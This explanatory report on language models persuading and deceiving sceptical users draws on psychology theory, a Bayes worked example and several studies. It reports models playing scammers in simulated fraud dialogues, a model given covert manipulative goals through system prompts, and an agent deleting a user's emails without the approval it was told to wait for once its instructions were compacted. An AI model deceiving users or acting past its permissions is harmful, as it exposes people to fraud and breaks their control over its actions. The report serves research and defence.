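# Persuasion and deception by conversational language models when the target is sceptical

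## Doubting targets and the replies they get

Conversational language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that reply to what a person types. People use them for advice, company and help with shopping, and fraudsters use them to write to people who believe they are talking to a human. In any of these settings, the person may doubt what the model writes. A common reply accepts the doubt as reasonable, answers part of it, and returns to whatever the model was recommending or asking for. Researchers in psychology, computer security and AI safety study how such conversations affect people, including whether they change their minds, act on what they read, or end up believing something false.

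### One doubt and two replies

In an invented case, the assistant on an appliance shop's website has recommended a heat-pump tumble dryer. The customer writes that the dryer will stand in an unheated garage and asks whether it will still dry a full load there in January. The assistant replies, "That's a fair thing to ask, garages do get cold. This model uses about half the electricity of an older dryer, and owners rate it very highly. Would you like to compare the two drum sizes?"

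The first sentence of the reply acknowledges the doubt, the second reassures the customer, and the third redirects them to the purchase. The assistant is the persuader, and the customer is the target, the person whose belief or conduct the reply could change. Nothing in the reply is rude or obviously false, but it reassures the customer about running costs and popularity when they asked about the cold.

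A different reply could have read: "It may not. Heat-pump dryers slow down in the cold, and the manual gives the lowest room temperature the maker allows. If your garage gets colder than that, look at a vented dryer instead." This reply answers the question and points the customer to an independent check, a source that the shop does not control. The earlier reply offers only partial reassurance, because it settles an easier question than the one the customer asked. Reassurance is also partial when it rests only on the speaker's word ("trust me, it will be fine in there").

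The pattern also appears in research material. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model played a scammer and another played an ordinary person as the target. In a sample dialogue, the target asks whether an investment platform is legitimate and whether other investors have reviewed it. The scammer dwells on encryption and then invites the target to register. Encryption protects data from outsiders, but it doesn't show whether the people who run the platform are thieves. The target eventually agrees to a small deposit.

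Targets can doubt different things:

- A doubt about the claim questions whether a statement is true. Will the dryer work in a cold garage?
- A doubt about the speaker questions whether the speaker is who or what it says it is. Does this chat window really belong to the shop?
- A doubt about the request questions whether the requested act is safe. Why does the assistant want a card number before it has checked the stock?

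Evidence that settles one of these doubts may not settle the others. Proof that the chat window belongs to the shop does not make it wise to type in a card number, and a persuader who answers a worry about a payment by showing credentials has answered a different, easier question. The mix of doubts also depends on the setting. Yuan and colleagues sorted their simulated targets' defences into ten families, most of which fall under one of the three doubts. In the English dialogues, scepticism about the speaker's credentials appeared in 74% and resistance to moving to a private channel, a doubt about the request, in 71%. Demands for evidence that a threatened consequence was real, a doubt about the claim, appeared in only 21%. The figures are coarse because the researchers gave each dialogue a single topic and let that topic count towards several families. Still, the order makes sense for fraud,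 where the danger depends on who is asking and what for. In a political argument, targets would presumably doubt the claim more often than the speaker or the request.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and social engineering

Jones and Bergen (2024), in their review of the field, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define influence as any way of changing someone's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is influence that works through the target's thinking and that the target could in principle resist. This excludes coercion, which *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) defines as changing someone's incentives by threatening and imposing costs. Jones and Bergen divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which openly uses reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide.

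Deception means causing a false belief that serves the speaker's aim. Jones and Bergen use the word more broadly to include a model's accidental falsehoods. They treat deception as a kind of manipulation, whereas *Inter-Agent Influence* treats deception and persuasion as separate processes. Manipulation can occur without deception. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of guilt-tripping someone into donating to charity, which is manipulative but need not involve a false belief.

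It is harder to say where manipulation begins. By one popular test, influence is manipulative if it bypasses the target's reasoning. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* objects that this test is too broad, because people also accept honest testimony without consciously reasoning about it. Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no clear line, and they mention the selective use of facts as a case that could fall on either side. The dryer reply is such a case. Both of its facts may be true, but if they leave the customer believing that the dryer suits a freezing garage, and the shop makes a sale as a result, the reply has deceived the customer.

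Ordinary definitions of lying require a speaker who disbelieves a statement and wants the listener to believe it, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all. Jones and Bergen avoid this problem by using the term "strategic deception". A system is strategically deceptive if it gives true answers when its instructions or rewards favour them, and misleading answers when its instructions or rewards favour misleading ones. An experimenter can test for this by changing the instructions and comparing the output, without needing a theory of the model's mind.

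In computer security, social engineering means attacking through a person rather than a machine. The glossary entry on *social engineering* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects several definitions. The narrowest covers tricking someone into revealing information such as a password, and the widest includes committing fraud by gaining a person's confidence and trust. The entry in SNIA's dictionary for the data-storage industry includes a definition from an international standard, which adds manipulating people into performing actions. That addition matters for conversational fraud because the harmful step is often a payment.

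### How a model keeps the tone and the thread

A language model produces each reply from the text of the conversation so far. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write this as

$$x_A^{t+1} = M(H^t \oplus x_U^{t+1})$$

Here $H^t$ is the history of all messages from both sides up to turn $t$, $x_U^{t+1}$ is the user's new message, and $\oplus$ joins the two end to end. The model $M$ takes the joined text and produces the assistant's next reply, $x_A^{t+1}$. It therefore processes the customer's worry about the garage together with the earlier recommendation and the friendly wording around it. A friendly message that returns to the recommendation is a likely continuation of a text like that.

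Training also shapes how models reply to doubting users. A model first learns to continue text of all kinds, and developers then fine-tune it for conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes how fine-tuning adapts models to follow instructions and keep up a persona, and how models pick up language patterns that people associate with empathy and trustworthiness. One by-product is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user even when that means giving an incorrect answer. Jones and Bergen add that embarrassment and the fear of losing a reputation discourage people from defending a bad position for long. These deterrents don't apply to models, which could keep producing arguments under pressure that a person would be unwilling to make.

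The developer can also put a system prompt ahead of the conversation, a text the user normally does not see. It sets rules and style, and can give the model a persona (a name, a job, a manner) and an aim. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) report experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants. They used system prompts to give Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as winning the participant over to one side of a policy question. Some prompts also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, while others gave only the goal and an instruction not to deceive or invent misinformation. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when the prompt specified techniques, compared with 8.8% when it gave only the goal. It is unclear how much of that 8.8% came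 from the goal, because the comparison group read information cards instead of talking to a model.

All of this holds only while the conversation fits in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Near the limit, many products replace the history with a summary, a step called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) quotes the warning that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, then shows its users: "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate."

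Wang and colleagues asked a model to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to delete any until the user approved. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the chat was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the user's condition. In a larger set of tests, summaries kept an average of only 17% of such conditions and did worst on long chats with many turns. The summaries still kept the task itself, because the summarising step favours objectives and next steps over the user's limits.

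Wang and colleagues did not test whether doubts are lost in the same way as instructions, but it seems likely. A customer might write on Monday that she will buy nothing until she has measured the temperature in the garage. By Friday, the assistant's summary might still mention the dryer but omit her condition about the garage.

### The same form from a doctor and a fraudster

A reader who sees only one reply to a doubting target cannot tell whether an honest speaker or a scammer sent it, because both may acknowledge the doubt, reassure the target and redirect them. For example, a patient tells her doctor that she does not want a new drug because she has heard that it causes muscle pain. The doctor replies that many patients worry about this, explains how often it happens and what they would do if it did, and suggests starting on a low dose. Most people would call this good medicine. The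 scammer in Yuan and colleagues' sample dialogue follows the same steps. Gressel and colleagues, who study romance-baiting scams (frauds that build affection or friendship over weeks and then steer the target into a false investment), describe the supportive talk in these scams as "benign in isolation".

The doctor and the fraudster differ mostly in things other than their wording. The doctor answered the patient's question, and the patient can check the answer with a pharmacist or a second doctor. The doctor would also have changed her advice if the risk had turned out to be serious. A fraudster steers each reassurance back to the payment, whatever the target says. *Inter-Agent Influence* argues that deception takes two skills that persuasion does not: working out what the target cannot verify, and keeping a false story consistent. If that is right, an independent check directly counters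 the first skill, and the target learns more from it than from studying the speaker's tone.

Akbulut and colleagues invented the non-profit organisations in their policy study. A quick search would have revealed this, so they barred participants from leaving the browser window. Their results for that study therefore describe people who could not independently check what they were told.

Honesty does not guarantee a good result either. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) points out that rational persuasion can cause harm, for instance when important information is missing. A doctor who does not know about a patient's other prescriptions may sincerely give well-reasoned advice that is dangerous.

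### Belief change, trust, compliance and detection

Studies of these conversations measure different outcomes. Belief change is the shift in what people think, usually measured on a numerical scale before and after the conversation. Trust is measured with questionnaires about the speaker. Compliance means that the target did what the speaker asked, and detection means that the target recognised either the deception or that the speaker was a machine. Readers can easily mistake a result for one of these outcomes for evidence about another.

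The clearest warning against this comes from Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They had models talk with 14,779 British adults about real petitions. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the conditions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few conditions, a moderate correlation could easily be missed (a rough 95% interval around the first figure runs from about −0.5 to 0.55), so I would put more weight on two other findings.

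Supplying facts about the issue was the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did, so a sceptic may change their attitude and still not sign.

Akbulut and colleagues found a similar difference between countries. Their Indian participants were more likely than the British and American ones to commit to an action on health and public policy, although their beliefs had strengthened less.

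Effects on attitudes and behaviour sometimes go together. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at changing attitudes and, in a separate study, at raising real donations. These results can be consistent with those of the petition study, which compares different ways of running a model rather than a model with human persuaders.

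Gressel and colleagues also found that trust and compliance went together. They had 22 volunteers text with two partners for a week without telling them that one was a language model. The volunteers trusted the model more, and 46% installed an app it suggested, compared with 18% for the human partner. But the partners recommended different apps under different pretexts, so trust may not explain the whole gap.

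Detection depends heavily on timing. After the researchers revealed that one partner was a model, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Earlier, during the week, nearly all of those who voiced a suspicion had concluded that they were talking to a human.

A target can fail to detect a scam and still not comply with it. In Yuan and colleagues' English dialogues, the simulated target identified the scam in 32.6% of cases and did what the scammer wanted in 5.4%. Another 41.3% ended with neither outcome, and the remaining dialogues broke down. Counting every undetected scam as a success would have raised the scammer's success rate from 5.4% to about two thirds.

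## What theories of persuasion and deception predict

Psychologists had studied how people resist persuasion and judge liars for decades before language models could hold a conversation. Their theories describe human speakers, and many of the experiments behind them used one written message or a short interview. The theories still make predictions, some of them conflicting, about a reply that acknowledges a doubt, reassures the target and redirects them.

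### Why people resist

The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced reactance theory in 1966. It holds that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom want to win it back. A customer who feels pushed towards one dryer may reject it for that reason alone. The theory therefore predicts that pressing a sceptical target will backfire, and that a reply which accepts the doubt and leaves the choice open will meet less resistance.

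In experiments, people were more likely on average to agree to a request when they were reminded that they could refuse. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many experiments) of choices in wording a message, such as whether to add "but you are free to refuse". Across 42 comparisons with 22,233 participants, adding this reminder had an average correlation of 0.175 with success. If half of all participants complied overall, about 59% would comply with the reminder and 41% without it.

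The reminder's effect varies considerably around the average. O'Keefe and Hoeken's 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of one more similar study would plausibly fall, ran from −0.008 to 0.346. The reminder usually helps, but in a particular setting it may do almost nothing. Reactance may not be the only reason it helps, since the reminder also sounds polite.

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that earlier research had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. A shopper who has heard many sales pitches learns that they often come just after "that's a great question". Once she recognises the phrase as a tactic, it stops reassuring her and may make her trust the seller less. According to *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of online marketing notes, people in the model judge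 both whether a tactic works and whether it is appropriate. A target can therefore notice a tactic and not mind it, as when a patient sees that her doctor is trying to calm her and is glad of it.

Working out a persuader's motive takes effort. According to the same notes, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that whether people do so depends on how readily the motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. Someone who is reading, thinking and typing at once may have little left for asking who set up the assistant and why. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe persuasion knowledge partly as literacy in common marketing tactics. People may know less about the tactics of chat assistants than about those of salespeople, because they have had much less time to learn them.

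Knowles and Linn's *Approach-Avoidance Model of Persuasion* (2004) treats a decision as a conflict between what draws a person towards an option and what holds them back. "Alpha" strategies make the offer more attractive, for example by explaining its benefits, while "omega" strategies find and reduce the sources of resistance. In the model, these sources include reactance, scepticism about the proposal and reluctance to change. Knowles called omega strategies understudied and underused in his university's announcement of the book, *UA Psychologist Publishes Research that Enhances the Art of Persuasion*.

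This distinction helps explain what goes wrong in partial reassurance. In the dryer example, the polite opening may have lowered the customer's resistance to being sold to, but the reassurance that followed was an alpha strategy. It gave her more reasons to want the dryer without addressing the doubt that held her back.

Neither alpha nor omega strategies are clearly stronger. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, only two of the 30 message choices had a prediction interval entirely above zero. One was an alpha strategy, giving more evidence, which had an average correlation of 0.225. The other was an omega strategy called "disrupt-then-reframe", in which the persuader briefly confuses the target and then restates the offer simply. Its average correlation was higher, at 0.287, but came from only 14 comparisons with 1,106 participants.

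### Answering an objection or only mentioning it

A persuader who knows of an objection can leave it out, which makes the message one-sided, or mention it, which makes the message two-sided. A two-sided message is refutational if it rebuts the objection and nonrefutational if it only mentions it. Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis found that refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones, and that nonrefutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided ones.

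In 1999 O'Keefe found the same order in a larger set of studies. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports his averages. Refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones across 42 studies (a correlation of 0.08), and nonrefutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided ones across 65 (a correlation of −0.05). By the same rough conversion as before, a message that refuted the objection would persuade 54% of targets, compared with 46% for one that left it out.

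Taken at face value, these results predict that a persuader who accepts a doubt and then changes the subject will do slightly worse than one who never mentions it, while one who answers the doubt will do slightly better. Partial reassurance falls between the two, and the meta-analyses have no category for it. Its effect would depend largely on whether the target notices that the persuader has answered an easier question.

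O'Keefe found that refuting the other side made messages more persuasive and more credible on topics other than advertising. In advertising, the few studies of refutational messages showed no significant difference in persuasiveness or credibility. Advertisements that only mentioned a drawback were more credible but no more persuasive. Similarly, when the shop's assistant remarks that garages do get cold, it may seem honest without selling any more dryers. *The impact of refutation on credibility*, an experiment with 853 teenagers, found that messages against binge drinking and marijuana were more credible when they refuted the other side than when they only mentioned it. The size of the benefit depended on the issue and on whether the argument was emotional or rational.

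O'Keefe found that the audience's initial position made no substantial difference to which kind of message worked better, for sceptics or supporters. The averages are also a poor guide to how any one message will perform. When O'Keefe and Hoeken pooled all 107 studies, the average effect fell to almost exactly zero, as one would expect from mixing refutational and nonrefutational messages, and the prediction interval ran from −0.277 to 0.273. Across all the message choices they examined, 90 of the 93 prediction intervals included both positive and negative values, even for a single condition.

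A larger problem in applying this research to conversations is that the target often raises the objection. In a typical study of one-sided and two-sided messages, the persuader decides whether to mention it, and some of the audience may never have thought of it. Mentioning it without an answer gives those people a new reason to disagree. A target who has just typed "will it work in a cold garage?" already has the objection in mind, so acknowledging it doesn't add a reason to disagree, and ignoring it would look evasive. The small penalty for nonrefutational messages may therefore shrink or disappear in a chat. The advantage of answering the objection seems more likely to carry over, because the target has asked for an answer.

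O'Keefe's 2002 paper examined more generally whether arguing well makes a persuader less persuasive, and mostly found small gains in persuasion. The average correlation with persuasion was 0.07 for naming the sources of information (13 studies) and 0.14 for spelling out the supporting argument (18 studies). The studies of named sources mostly used good ones, so that result may not hold for weak sources.

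Scrutiny is the exception, because the more closely people examine a message, the more the quality of its arguments affects them. Hard questions from the target therefore help an honest adviser with good evidence and hurt a fraudster, so the fraudster has a reason to redirect the conversation quickly, before the target can consider whether the reassurance answered the question.

### Believing by default and adapting to suspicion

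The theories so far concern persuasion in general. Two others deal with lies and differ on what matters most once a target becomes suspicious.

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, set out truth-default theory in 2014. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for IAI, he writes that people tend to believe others unless something triggers suspicion or doubt. Until then, they don't consider that they might be hearing a lie. This habit usually serves them well, because most of what people say to each other is honest, and checking all of it would make ordinary conversation impossible. But it also means that they occasionally believe a lie.

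Several things can trigger suspicion, including an obvious motive to lie, a story that contradicts itself, a clash with known facts or a warning from someone else. The target then suspends judgement and looks for evidence. If she finds enough, she concludes that the speaker is lying, and otherwise she goes back to believing the speaker.

That last step implies that a model can overcome a target's doubt without proving anything. If its reply does not give her enough evidence of a lie, her suspicion should fade by itself, so partial reassurance could easily be enough. The theory also puts more weight on what a speaker says, and how it fits the facts, than on nervous behaviour. This suits text chat, where the target cannot see or hear the speaker. The reply should fail when it contradicts something the target knows or can find out.

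The main criticism is that people may not have a default. Street, a psychologist, proposes instead that people are adaptive lie detectors, who rely on good clues when they have them and otherwise make an informed guess from what they know about the situation. On this account, people usually believe each other because honesty is usually the best guess, but they should lean towards disbelief when they expect lies.

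Levine and his critic Street later compared their theories in *Lie–truth judgments* and concluded that the two propose very different mental processes but make many of the same predictions about behaviour. The predictions should differ when a suspicious target hears a smooth reply and finds no evidence either way. Levine's truth-default theory predicts that she will go back to believing the speaker. Street's account predicts that she will go back to whatever the situation suggests, so someone who has received an unexpected investment offer and knows how common such frauds are should stay doubtful.

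David Buller and Judee Burgoon's interpersonal deception theory, published in 1996, pays more attention to the speaker. EBSCO's *Interpersonal deception theory* says the theory treats deception as an exchange in which both people adjust to each other. A deceiver may state something false, hide the truth or avoid a clear answer. McGraw Hill's *Theory Abstracts* adds that if the listener seems doubtful, the deceiver can change their presentation to reduce suspicion. Doing all this can overload the deceiver and produce telltale signs, which listeners usually miss because they are inclined to believe.

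For adaptation to work, deceivers must be able to tell when someone suspects them. In *Interpersonal Deception*, Burgoon, Buller and colleagues paired friends and strangers for interviews. Interviewees lied or told the truth, and the researchers made some interviewers moderately or highly suspicious. Participants perceived suspicion when it was present, which supports the theory's first step. They also perceived deceit, so adaptation doesn't always succeed.

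The theory predicts that a deceiver will tailor replies to the target's particular doubt, offering credentials if the target doubts the speaker and assurances of safety if the target doubts the request. If the target isn't satisfied, the deceiver is expected to try something else. Voicing a doubt therefore helps the deceiver by revealing what to address. A language model can adapt in this way without noticing the doubt in the human sense, since its replies depend on what the target writes. The prediction about telltale signs applies less well to models because they do not get nervous, and a text chat would hide nervousness anyway. Contradictions over a long conversation are more likely to reveal a model's deception.

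Critics of interpersonal deception theory complain that it consists of 18 general propositions with no single mechanism connecting them. This makes it hard to refute. If a deceiver becomes smoother under suspicion, researchers can call it adaptation, and if the deceiver stumbles, they can call it a telltale sign. The theory becomes useful only when researchers say in advance which they expect.

Researchers could use conversations with models to test how much a speaker gains by adapting to a target's doubts. They could give some doubting targets a plausible reply written beforehand and others a reply fitted to their particular doubt. If both worked equally well, truth-default theory would be enough to explain the result. If the fitted reply worked much better, the speaker's adaptation would explain more of the result.

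### How much a smooth explanation should count

In Street's account, judging a speaker is a kind of Bayesian reasoning, in which people start with an estimate and revise it as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the size of each revision, including how much a good answer to a doubt should reassure someone. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A caller says he is from the target's bank and asks her to move some money. She puts the chance of fraud at 20%. She asks why the transfer is necessary, and he gives a smooth explanation. Suppose that 90% of fraudsters can do this, and 95% of honest callers. Writing $F$ for fraud, $H$ for an honest caller and $E$ for the evidence, Bayes' rule is

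$$P(F \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(E \mid F)\,P(F) + P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}$$

With the smooth explanation as the evidence, this becomes

$$P(F \mid E) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.20}{0.90 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.18}{0.94} \approx 0.19$$

The explanation has lowered the chance of fraud from 20% to about 19%. Now suppose she makes an independent check by saying that she will hang up and ring the number printed on her bank card, and that 90% of fraudsters would refuse, perhaps by insisting that there is no time, but only 5% of honest callers would. Of 1,000 such calls, 200 would be from fraudsters and 800 from honest callers.

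| What the caller does | Fraudsters | Honest callers | Chance of fraud afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a smooth explanation | 180 | 760 | 180 / 940 ≈ 19% |
| Refuses the independent check | 180 | 40 | 180 / 220 ≈ 82% |
| Agrees to the independent check | 20 | 760 | 20 / 780 ≈ 3% |

The strength of a behaviour as evidence depends on how much more often one kind of caller does it than the other. Refusing the check is strong evidence of fraud because fraudsters refuse 18 times as often as honest callers. Both kinds of caller nearly always explain themselves smoothly, so a smooth explanation is weak evidence and barely offsets a refusal. If explaining smoothly and refusing are independent within each group, a caller who does both has an 81% probability of being a fraudster, compared with 82% given the refusal alone.

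These figures depend on the assumptions, and the ones about refusal are the most doubtful because some honest organisations handle checks badly. If 30% of honest callers refused, a refusal would raise the chance of fraud to only 43%, which is still more than double the starting figure. Fraudsters could also learn to agree, as interpersonal deception theory would predict. If 60% of them agreed to a call to the bank and hoped that the target wouldn't bother to make it, agreement would lower the chance of fraud only to about 14%. The target should therefore make the call even if the caller agrees to it, using a number that the caller did not supply.

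### Why reassurance may still work

By this arithmetic, a smooth explanation should hardly move anyone. There are several reasons why it might.

People may overestimate how hard it is for a fraudster to explain himself well. Suppose the target believes that only 30% of fraudsters could do it, perhaps because she remembers scam emails full of mistakes. With everything else unchanged, the same explanation would lower her estimate from 20% to about 7%. She would be reasoning correctly from an outdated figure. Language models make this error more likely because they let a fraudster with poor English write fluent, professional messages. Street notes that people also hold wrong beliefs about which clues give liars away, and that training improves their accuracy only modestly.

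The explanation may also feel more informative than it is because failing to explain would have been alarming. In the same example, that failure would have raised the chance of fraud to 33%. A target who feared this is relieved to hear a fluent answer, although the chance of fraud has barely changed.

If truth-default theory is right, some targets don't weigh the explanation. They look for a sign of lying, find none, and return to believing. Under Bayes' rule, such a target would still put the chance of fraud near 20%, but under truth-default theory she would stop thinking about fraud. Records of belief after each turn of a conversation could show which of these happens, and whether a person who accepts an excuse was convinced by it or just stopped looking for problems.

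A target may comply without becoming less suspicious. Acknowledging her doubts can remove the irritation that reactance theory describes, and after a courteous answer she may feel rude if she keeps asking questions. If a friendly caller asks her to transfer money, ringing the bank to check takes time and shows him that she doesn't trust him. She may still think there is a one-in-five chance of fraud and make the transfer anyway, because refusing has become more uncomfortable than complying.

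## Simulated conversations between models

Experimenters can study what happens after a target expresses doubt by having one language model play the persuader and another play the target. These conversations are cheap to run, nobody loses money, and every reply is recorded. But the target is a model instructed to act like a person, and researchers don't yet know how well it does so.

### Eight models as scammers and targets

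Yuan and colleagues ran 18,648 such dialogues, about half in Chinese and half in English. They took ten types of fraud, including fake investments, online romance and police impersonation, from case descriptions that China's Ministry of Public Security had published. Each of eight models played the scammer against all eight, including itself. The scammer's instructions described the fraud in some detail, but the target's contained little detail. In the printed example, the target is an ordinary online shopper who wants to know what has happened to an order. Both sides had to use placeholders instead of real account numbers, links and sums of money.

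A dialogue ended when the target did what the scammer wanted, when the target identified the scam, when the conversation broke down, or after ten turns. The scammer model reported the outcome, and two trained annotators checked each report against the transcript and corrected the wrong ones.

The scammer succeeded in 4.1% of the Chinese dialogues and 5.4% of the English ones. Targets identified the scam more often in Chinese (37.9%) than in English, and fewer Chinese dialogues ended unresolved (29.6%). In both languages, the unresolved dialogues lasted more than nine turns on average, so some might have ended differently with a higher turn limit. The remaining dialogues, about 28% of the Chinese and 21% of the English, broke down after fewer than three turns on average, mostly because a model's safety rules interrupted the role-play. Excluding the dialogues that broke down, the scammer's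 success rates would be 5.7% in Chinese and 6.8% in English.

These averages conceal large differences between models. The table gives the English results.

| Model | Success as scammer | Scammers' success against it | Scams it identified as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% | 1.5% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.2% | 0.8% | 30.0% |
| Grok-4 | 8.5% | 4.2% | 43.7% |
| SparkDesk 3.5 | 2.5% | 1.8% | 24.7% |
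| GLM-4.6 | 2.3% | 8.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.4% | 8.0% | 20.3% |
| ERNIE 4.0 | 1.1% | 2.3% | 35.7% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.4% | 16.5% | 22.6% |

The most successful scammer succeeded about 30 times as often as the least successful, and the most vulnerable target was scammed about 20 times as often as the least vulnerable. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 (10.1%) and Claude (9.8%) had the highest success rates as scammers, and Llama was scammed most often as a target (11.6%). The overall rate of 5% therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers included. They left out OpenAI's GPT models, which refused to write scam messages at the first turn however the researchers worded the task. The results cover only models that would write such messages, and Yuan and colleagues warn against reading them as a safety ranking.

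A scammer can succeed more often without arousing less suspicion. When Claude played the scammer in English, targets identified the scam in 51.1% of dialogues. With Llama as the scammer, they did so in only 8.5%, but 75% of the dialogues ended inconclusively. Perhaps Llama rarely asked for anything specific enough for the target to accept or reject.

### From a request for reviews to a deposit

The investment dialogue mentioned at the start of this report shows how a successful scammer handled a series of doubts. Grok-4 played an investment analyst, and Llama, one of the easier targets, played the customer. The customer made three requests before agreeing to pay.

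| The target asks for | The reply offers | The reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews from other investors | Encryption, and a story about one investor's profits | Whether anyone outside the company vouches for it |
| Contact details of current clients | Encryption again, a privacy policy, and testimonials "verified internally" | Whether these clients exist |
| A trial, or a way to start with less money | Encouragement to begin with a modest deposit | Whether the target could get the money back |

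The story about the profitable investor resembles a review, but the target has only the scammer's word for it. The target's second request comes closest to an independent check, and the scammer refuses it, citing privacy. An honest firm might also keep its clients' details private, so this refusal is weaker evidence of fraud than refusing to let someone ring their own bank. But an honest firm could suggest another check, such as looking it up in a financial regulator's register. This scammer suggests none, and the target does not ask for one.

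The target then stops asking whether the platform is legitimate and asks whether it can risk less money. The scammer had already proposed a small test investment in the reply about encryption, so the target's request is close to the scammer's goal, and the scammer only has to agree. A small deposit limits the loss, but it cannot show that the platform is legitimate, since the people who run a fraudulent platform can display any balance they like.

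After two more exchanges, the target promises to open an account and make the deposit, and the dialogue counts as a success. The target never makes the deposit, even in the simulation. The label records a stated intention, and a person who made the same promise might still stop at the payment page.

The target thanks the scammer for his explanations and reassurance, although none of the scammer's replies shows that the platform is genuine. Truth-default theory would predict this, because the target has found no clear sign of a lie. A more mundane explanation is that developers train models to be polite and cooperative. One transcript is not enough to show which explanation is right, and the outcome in this one occurred in about one in 20 dialogues.

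### Ten tactics and ten defences

To find recurring tactics, Yuan and colleagues combined each side's messages in a dialogue into one text. Software converted each text into numbers that represent its meaning and grouped similar texts into topics. Two researchers then sorted the topics by hand into ten families of scammer tactics and ten of target defences. The table shows the share of English dialogues in which each family appeared. One dialogue can count towards several families.

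| Scammer's tactic | Share | Corresponding defence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoking an institution's authority | 18% | Checking identity through official channels | 53% |
| Creating urgency | 78% | Delaying on purpose | 54% |
| Threatening a loss | 32% | Demanding evidence for the threat | 21% |
| Collecting personal data | 45% | Disclosing as little as possible | 41% |
| Moving to a private channel | 84% | Resisting the move | 71% |
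| Displaying professional credentials | 84% | Doubting the credentials | 74% |
| Offering small rewards | 56% | Resisting a sense of obligation | 41% |
| Exploiting earlier commitments | 40% | Being ready to leave | 2% |
| Building rapport | 20% | Keeping an emotional distance | 19% |
| Disguising payments as fees or deposits | 49% | Checking unusual payments | 38% |

Yuan and colleagues see each defence as a counter to a particular tactic. They drew up the lists of defences and tactics by hand, which may partly explain the pairing.

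Targets showed readiness to leave in only 1.8% of the English dialogues and in none of the Chinese ones. They ended many dialogues by identifying the scam, but they hardly ever treated leaving as a separate option. The printed instructions asked the target for a response in each turn, whereas a person can close the window without explaining why, or put off replying and forget about it.

The researchers also estimated which defence follows which tactic. They arranged the results in a matrix with one row for each tactic and one column for each defence:

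$$P(D_j \mid A_i) = \frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_k N_{ik}}$$

Here $N_{ij}$ is the number of times that a target's reply in family $D_j$ follows a scammer's message in family $A_i$, and the sum runs over all the defences. The row for urgency, for example, gives the shares of replies that delay, question credentials, and so on, which add up to one. In Chinese, the replies concentrated on resisting a private channel and doubting credentials, while in English they were more varied. The languages differed most in how targets responded to rapport building, for which Cramér's V, a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.42. For the other named tactics, it was between 0.12 and 0.33.

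The English half of the matrix rests on about 1.2 million transitions, but the dialogues contain only about 60,000 exchanges, which gives 20 transitions per exchange. An average English dialogue had about five tactics and four defences, so this ratio is consistent with counting every exchange once for each pair of tactic and defence. If the labels describe whole dialogues, as the notes to the paper's tables state, the matrix mostly shows which tactics and defences occur in the same conversation. The significance tests would also exaggerate the evidence, because they treat the transitions as independent observations.

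The analysis has a larger gap for a study of sceptical targets, because none of its ten tactics consists of answering a doubt. The remarks about encryption might count as displaying credentials, but the privacy excuse for withholding client contacts does not clearly fit any of the ten.

The matrix also covers only how the target responds to the scammer's tactics. To learn what scammers do after a doubt, we would need $P(A_i^{t+1} \mid D_j^{t})$, the probability that the scammer uses tactic $i$ in the turn after the target uses defence $j$. Yuan and colleagues do not report this probability, and readers cannot recover it from the published matrix with Bayes' rule, which would give only the probability that a certain tactic came before the doubt.

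### Buyers with written conditions

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, gave simulated targets much more specific doubts. Badhe (2025), whom Squire cites, had shown that a model-based agent can conduct an entire scam call. Squire tested whether ten current models would run a common fraud when asked. The models played a seller who gives away patio furniture but wants a delivery fee in advance. In the real scam, the furniture never arrives.

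The same model played the buyer, following one of four descriptions, and each seller model had 30 conversations with each kind of buyer. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations. Some sellers refused the task or stopped to warn the buyer. In the 1,004 conversations where the seller played its part, 73% of buyers paid. Half of the conversations that ended in payment took three turns or fewer.

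| Buyer | What it takes to get a payment, according to the instructions | Buyers who paid when the seller played |
|---|---|---|
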